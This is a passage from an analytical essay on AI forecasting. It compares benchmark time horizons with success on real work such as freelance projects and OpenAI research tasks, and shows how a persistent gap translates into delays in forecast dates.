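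Forecasters would also like to know whether the gap is growing. The approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this result is fragile. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4 points, with a standard error of 12. In one of the three projects, the approval rate rose faster than the automatic score. METR considers the size of the gap well established but the evidence for a trend weak.

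### Freelance projects

AI agents have the most practice in software. The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and product design. According to Scale Labs, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

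The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16 per cent. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives 16.1 per cent, and the published table now gives 15.8. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent.

The index shows how poorly a horizon measured on one set of tasks can predict success on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, close to the median length of these projects. If that horizon had carried over, the model would have completed roughly half of the projects, but it completed only 4.2 per cent. The type of work probably explains much of the difference. Many of the projects require the agent to see and operate graphical software, and METR had already found far shorter horizons for that kind of work. The standard is also higher, since the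 work has to be at least as good as a professional's.

No value of *g* would fix that prediction, because there is no 50 per cent horizon to convert unless success falls as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the index doesn't fall with project length and, if anything, rises slightly. Models still can't transcribe music well, a quick job for a skilled person, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take people hours. There are so few successes in each range of lengths that a moderate slope could go undetected.

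Part of the rise since October comes from changes to the harness. The newer agents can work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticises their work before they submit it. Their budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at launch.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3 per cent, but the judge's pass rate for the next two models was far too high. Correcting test scores by a fixed factor may therefore fail for models that weren't used to set the factor.

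| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it submitted was misshapen and had no surface textures. An AI judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between them. But a forecaster who relied on it would have thought freelance work was two or three times closer to automation than it was.

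### Three hours or fifteen minutes

The largest published gap for AI research itself comes from comparing two sources. METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about three hours. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam inferred an 80 per cent horizon of roughly 15 minutes, a twelfth of METR's figure, from a chart of how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks for the company's own staff. His figure covers the first seven months of the year, and July was about the same as the average.

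Naam also gives gaps of 16 and 44 times, but these compare the 15 minutes with horizons that nobody measured. The 16-fold gap uses a four-hour horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which he worked out from the model's score on Epoch's index. The 44-fold gap uses the 11-hour horizon that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecast for July 2026.

Even the gap of 12 is between figures that aren't directly comparable, as Naam accepts. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier read records of real sessions, decided whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. OpenAI's figures also cover whatever models its staff were using between January and July, while METR's figure is for one model from another company.

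The definition of success also differs. Naam's 15-minute figure includes only tasks that the agent completed without human intervention. METR's agents also work alone, but nobody is there to interrupt them. A researcher at OpenAI may step in because the agent is slow or because they now want something different. Some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

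The whole gap could come from whose time is measured. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than regular maintainers on the same repairs because they didn't know the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for a researcher who already knew the project, a 15-minute task would take an outsider between 75 minutes and four and a half hours at the same ratios. METR's three-hour horizon is within that range, so the two horizons might describe tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI doesn't specify whose time the classifier estimated, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from timing different people and how much comes from real research being harder.

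### From a gap to a delay

A gap in task length has a surprisingly modest effect on dates if it stays constant. Suppose the test horizon doubles every *D* months. The real horizon is *g* times shorter, so it reaches any given length later by

delay = *D* · log₂ *g*

If *g* is 10, log₂ *g* is 3.3, so the delay is about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 23 months if it doubles every seven. A *g* of 7, the merge study's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would mean a delay of 11 or 20 months. Even a *g* of 100 would mean only 27 or 47 months, because each doubling halves the remaining gap.

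The delay is much less predictable if *g* changes. The next table shows how long the real horizon takes to reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). The test horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, and *g* starts at 10.

| What happens to the gap | Months until a working month | Months until a working year |
|---|---|---|
| There is no gap | 15 | 30 |
| *g* stays at 10 | 28 | 43 |
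| *g* doubles every year | 43 | 64 |
| *g* halves every year | 21 | 32 |

If *g* doubles every year, it cancels one of the test horizon's three yearly doublings, so the real horizon doubles every six months instead of every four. The delay is then over two years for the first milestone and nearly three for the second, and it keeps growing. If *g* doubled every four months, the real horizon would never grow, however much the test results improved. The merge study is too noisy to show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

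The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, has a detailed model for turning such trends into dates. One of its milestones is an *automated coder*, an AI that could do all the coding work at a leading AI company. The model requires an estimate of how long a horizon on METR-style tasks an AI would need to reach that milestone. No experiment can determine this, because it depends on how much harder a company's coding is than METR's tasks, so the forecasters have to use their judgment. In 2026 they cut the required horizon from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings. That brings the milestone forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or eleven if it doubles every seven.

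Another assumption in the model, about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder to achieve than the one before, has a far larger effect. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original study, remarked in January 2026 that changing this assumption can move the forecast date for the automated coder between 2028 and 2050. One of the group's forecasters replied that the date could be later still, since the model also allows progress to slow down. That forecaster's own settings gave 2035 when doublings got neither easier nor harder.

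A simplified calculation shows why the assumption matters. Ten doublings at four months each take 40 months. If each doubling after the first takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all ten take 26 months, and if each takes 10 per cent more, they take 64. But after three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only about two and a half months apart, which is too little to detect with horizons as uncertain as METR's.

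### Forecasts that were too cautious and too hopeful

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the time horizon of the best model at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

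Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She based this on the model having solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, rather than on the 12-hour estimate, which had a very wide margin of error. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's current suite can't be used to check that guess because it is unreliable above 16 hours.

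Cotra also gave a reason why real projects might fall to AI sooner than their length suggests. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging between several programmers, but they can split a month's work, and they nearly always split a year's. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete a project of any size. Her colleague Tom suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would rise more slowly once the work could be divided. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

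The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported a similar error among a larger group in 2026. It said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Like Cotra's forecast, the experts' forecasts concern how quickly test scores rise. The experts could underestimate that pace and still be too hopeful about what the scores mean for ordinary work.

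Experts made that second mistake in early 2025, when METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. METR says the result surprised its staff and other experts, partly because the best models could already complete 40 to 52 per cent of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The slowdown may not have lasted. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers about early 2026, and their median estimates were that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, although METR gives reasons to doubt such large gains.

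A forecaster who makes both mistakes can still get a date about right, because one mistake makes the date too late and the other too early. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood how tests relate to real work.

### Can forecasters just extend the trend?

Some forecasters would reply that they don't need to know what complexity is, because the horizon of the best models has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, whatever it measures. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It also found that rates of improvement on nine benchmarks from other fields were generally similar to the original doubling every seven months. Horizons calculated from the WeirdML test were almost four times as long as METR's in early 2026 but doubled at a similar pace, about every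 five months.

This is a good argument for long-range forecasts. If fields differ in level but improve at similar rates, *g* is roughly constant and adds only a fixed delay. Whether *g* is 5 or 50 matters little to someone asking if AI will be able to do month-long software projects by 2035, because the difference would be about 13 months with a four-month doubling time and 23 months with a seven-month one.

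However, the nine benchmarks are also tests, so their agreement shows that the gap between one test and another is fairly stable, but the gap between tests and work may not be. The direct evidence on work is thin and mixed. OpenAI's later figures for its research tasks implied that the 50 per cent horizon was doubling every five or six months, which roughly fits the argument, but the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Within one generation of models, the AI judge of freelance projects went from being accurate to giving scores more than twice as high as they should have been.

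The speed of the trend could also change for reasons unrelated to the tasks. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a recent METR report on Anthropic. In the report, METR guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in the company's progress is due to AI's contribution to research. The report relies on data that Anthropic hasn't published. Naam, however, argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in the models speeds up the next one by less.

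Forecasters can avoid having to compare tests with work by sampling the work itself, as the Remote Labor Index does. Its score of 16 per cent applies directly to similar freelance projects. But the index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, and its trend can be extended in ways that give very different forecasts. The best score rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in about nine months. If it gains the same number of percentage points in the next nine months, it will reach 29 per cent. If the odds of success grow by the same factor as before, it will reach 58 per cent, and if the score itself is multiplied by the same factor, it will reach nearly 100. To choose between these curves, a forecaster would have to know how much harder the remaining projects are than the ones Fable 5 completed, which can't be determined from their length in hours.
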